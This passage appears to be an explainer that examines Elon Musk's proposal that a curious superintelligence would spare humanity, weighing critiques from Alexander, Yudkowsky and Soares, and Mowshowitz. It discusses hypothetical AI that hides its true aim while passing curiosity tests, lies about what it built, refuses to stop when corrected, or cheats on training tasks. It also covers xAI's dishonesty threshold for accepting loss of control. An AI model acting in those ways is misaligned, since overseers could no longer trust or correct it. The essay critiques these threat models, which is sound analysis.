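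It isn't clear which of these bonuses works best. Yang and colleagues list six methods, including *CDE*, and say that nobody has compared them on the same tests. The methods also reward different things. One of the six, INTUITOR, trains a model only to be more certain of its own answers, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding surprise.

None of this research shows that a leading AI system was trained with a curiosity bonus, though some may have been, since developers keep many details of their training private. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base make it hard to argue that a language model needs such a bonus to become good at mathematics, because ordinary rewards and some randomness produced most of the improvement. Branwen's explanation fits best here, since the model began with what people had already discovered and written down. These tests can't show whether the same approach would work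 for research problems, where no human solution exists and correct answers may be too rare for a model to find by chance.

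## The proposal to make AI safe by making it curious

Elon Musk wants AI systems to be curious because he thinks it would make them safe. He proposed this in July 2023, when he introduced xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. Other developers rely on obedience or good values for safety, but Musk expects curiosity to be the reason a system far more capable than people would let them live. Steven Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view, that curiosity would compete with what people want from an AI.

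### Musk's proposal and its later versions

*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes Musk as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than a world without people. He said that people are probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together.

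Musk preferred making AI curious to programming it with a moral code. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's two reasons in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023): someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and a system that has learned what is good might flip and pursue the opposite. Alexander answers that Musk is also choosing the system's goal, only less directly. He sees little evidence that such flips happen, and adds that a curious system could also flip and come to prefer dull things to interesting ones.

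In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk proposed giving Grok the same aim as xAI, which is to understand the universe. He argued that a system with this aim has to be curious, has to exist, and should want more intelligence of more kinds. It should also want humanity to continue, because it will want to know where humanity goes. Musk doesn't expect people to control a system vastly more intelligent than they are, and he claims only that this aim makes a good outcome more likely.

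Musk repeated the idea in July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, and again that October in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese digest of the October interview, he said that a curious AI would support people to see what they become. He also said that a vastly more intelligent AI probably wouldn't care about people, and would leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the forest. Such indifference would protect people much less than curiosity would, since people also cut down forests where chimpanzees live.

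### What xAI has published

xAI describes its purpose in similar terms. In its August 2025 risk management framework, the company wrote of helping people better understand the universe, and in its June 2026 framework it added that it would do this through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

Saying that an AI should be curious doesn't explain how to train it to be. When Patel asked how xAI would stop a model from cheating on its training tasks, Musk described "debuggers", tools that would trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to the data or training stage that caused it. Such tools might detect a lack of curiosity, but they wouldn't instill it. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), an early version of its safety framework, lists as safeguards training Grok to refuse harmful requests, interrupting the internal activity that leads to hazardous answers, and filtering questions and answers.

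One of xAI's tests does concern truth. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the company would accept the risk of losing control of a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. According to the same article, xAI published this limit a week before announcing the release of a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. The company explained that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. None of these measures would make a model curious.

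### The argument as four premises

If curiosity is to protect people by itself, Musk's argument needs all of the following.

1. Humanity is more interesting to the system than anything it could put in humanity's place.
2. A system that finds people interesting will leave them free and well.
3. The system will stay interested.
4. Developers can give a system this kind of curiosity.

### More interesting than what?

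A system that could take over the solar system would have more options than the two Musk compares, humanity and rocks. Patel suggested it might prefer something it could make from humanity's atoms. Musk replied that wiping people out would give the system a very small number of extra robots, all alike, and lose the information humanity carries. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the system could make its robots different from one another.

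Musk is right that the gain would be small. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect the rest would lose little by leaving it alone. But people don't give things away just because they can spare them. Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 with the example of a man who has $170 billion and still won't give a stranger $77, about the same fraction of his wealth. And the Earth's share isn't small until the system can get most of its energy from space.

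Yudkowsky and Soares think a love of truth wouldn't give the system a reason to keep people either. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. People need farmland, houses and a mild climate, and spend most of their time on things other than research. A system that wanted as much knowledge as possible could use the same land and energy for laboratories and computers.

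This objection is convincing about truth in general, because a computer can print true sums forever without people. It is less convincing about curiosity. A system curious about the stars would have little use for people, but one curious about what people will do next could learn that only from them. Musk's argument therefore requires a system that is more curious about what people will do than about anything else it could learn with the same resources.

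Whether a curious AI would want people around depends on what it counts as interesting. Alexander notes that by some mathematical measures of complexity, people are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people. This is the noisy television problem, in which a curious system keeps watching static because it can't predict it. The system might also find fingerprint formation the least predictable thing about people and grow fingers in vats to study it. People find each other interesting partly because they are social animals. A system without that bias might prefer beetles, which have about 400,000 known species.

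### What happens to animals that interest people

Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and might make half of humanity suffer as a control group.

Harry Harlow, whose monkeys worked at puzzles without food rewards, is an uncomfortable example. He later wanted to know what infant monkeys need from their mothers and from each other, so he took infants from their mothers and kept some in complete isolation for up to a year, which left them severely disturbed. He was intensely interested in monkeys, and isolating them was the most direct way to answer his question.

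Chimpanzees are a better example for Musk, who told Patel that people could exterminate them but have set up protected zones instead. Jane Goodall began watching wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania in 1960, and researchers are still there. Studying how chimpanzees live in the wild requires leaving them there, and an AI that wanted to know what a free civilisation would do next would likewise need one to watch.

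This gives such a system a good reason to leave people free, but not to help them. Field biologists often let a wild animal starve because feeding it would change the behaviour they came to study. An AI with the same attitude might study a famine without relieving it. It might also need only one free population and use everyone else for experiments.

Chimpanzees haven't benefited much from human interest, either. They are endangered, mostly because people hunt them, spread diseases to them and clear their forests. People also put many of them in laboratories out of curiosity. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees only in 2015, after an expert panel found most of it unnecessary and campaigners objected for years. Concern for the animals probably did more than curiosity to get them out of laboratories.

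### Whether the interest would last

Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. According to Alexander, once they had learned the answer, they returned to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. He expects a curious AI to lose interest in happy people in the same way. It might also find that studying a few thousand people closely and then simulating the rest took fewer resources than maintaining a society.

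The curiosity bonuses that designers have tried make this problem look worse. An AI rewarded for learning progress would lose interest in people once its predictions about them stopped improving. One rewarded for prediction error might ignore people and watch television static instead, because static is always unpredictable.

Musk could reply that humanity keeps changing. Someone who knew everything about the people of 1526 would know very little about smartphones, and a simulation might turn out differently from real history. This reply works if the AI wants to know what will happen to these particular people. If it wants to know how civilisations behave in general, simulated ones might be enough, and so might the intelligent lizards that Alexander imagines an AI creating in our place.

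An AI that wanted to know humanity's future might still not preserve humanity. Mowshowitz points out that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". A system that wants its questions settled therefore has a reason to end complicated things. Musk's proposal needs a system that enjoys open questions, because that system would have a reason to keep complicated things going.

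### Getting the right curiosity into a system

Developers can reward a system for curious behaviour, but many different aims can produce it. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. Its actual aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. The game-playing agent that ran past its coin had a similar fault, which nobody could see until the coin was moved.

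xAI couldn't reliably get even a simpler trait, truth-seeking, from its model Grok. In 2025, the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said afterwards that it had been too eager to please. This episode isn't evidence about how a curious superintelligence would treat people.

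Musk's answer to such doubts is that physical tests will expose errors, since a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were rigorous about physics and still served those governments. An AI could likewise get the physics right and lie to people about what it had built. Testing a rocket shows whether its designer understood rockets, but not what the designer wants.

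Mistakes would also be hard to undo. Alexander argues that the owner of an obedient AI could order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that cared only about satisfying its curiosity would have no reason to stop.

### Curiosity alongside other values

The simplest fix is to give the system other values too. Alexander thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. Human scientists already balance curiosity with other values. A neurologist who is curious about her neighbour's brain doesn't open his skull, because she also cares about his welfare.

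Musk sometimes seems to want this too. He told The Economist that AI should care about humanity and want people to be happy and prosper. But then caring has to take priority whenever it conflicts with curiosity, and developers have to know how to make a system care. Musk proposed curiosity partly to avoid deciding whose values to program, but someone would still have to decide what counts as people doing well. This version could be safe, but its safety would come from the other values rather than from curiosity.

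### A taste for variety

Another version of the proposal still centres on curiosity. Musk told Patel that an AI should increase both the amount of intelligence and its "scope", meaning the number of kinds. Extra copies of the same robot add little, whereas losing humanity would remove a whole kind of intelligence.

An invented formula shows how this could help. Suppose a system divides its resources between people (h) and robots (m), and tries to maximise

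value = √h + 10√m

Given equal resources, robots are ten times as interesting as people. Without square roots in the formula, the system would give the robots everything. The square roots make each addition to the same kind worth less than the one before, so the best division gives people 1/101 of the total, or about 1 per cent. If there were a million kinds of robot, each ten times as interesting as people, people would get about one part in 100 million. If the resource is all the Sun's light, that share is still around 20 times what falls on the Earth.

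Humanity therefore doesn't have to be the most interesting thing in the solar system, which answers much of Patel's and Mowshowitz's objection. But the formula protects people only because it counts them as a separate kind. A system that counted "intelligent life" as one kind could replace people with some other intelligent life. One that made finer distinctions might treat people in cities and people in tanks as two kinds, and keep some of each. And if a system kept inventing new kinds, humanity's share would keep shrinking.

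A curious system might also be careful with anything it couldn't rebuild. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a loss would be permanent and better information will come later, it makes sense to be more cautious than the expected benefits alone would justify. An AI that didn't yet understand people would have this reason to preserve them. The reason would weaken as the AI learned more, and might disappear once it could store a complete record of everyone.

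Rarity can also attract interest that harms a species. As the great auk, a flightless seabird, became scarce, collectors paid more for specimens. In 1844, hunters on an Icelandic island killed the last known breeding pair for a buyer.

An AI that valued variety would protect people only if it valued living, free people as a kind that no record or simulation could replace, and placed no value on varieties of misery. Developers would also need a way to train an AI to have these values. Musk defended the idea to Patel in a few sentences that covered none of this. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a related idea in a simple simulated world. The agent lost reward when its actions changed how well it could pursue a different goal, and it learned to do its task while disturbing less of its surroundings. But that penalty preserves the agent's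 own options, and people could lose their freedom without reducing those options.
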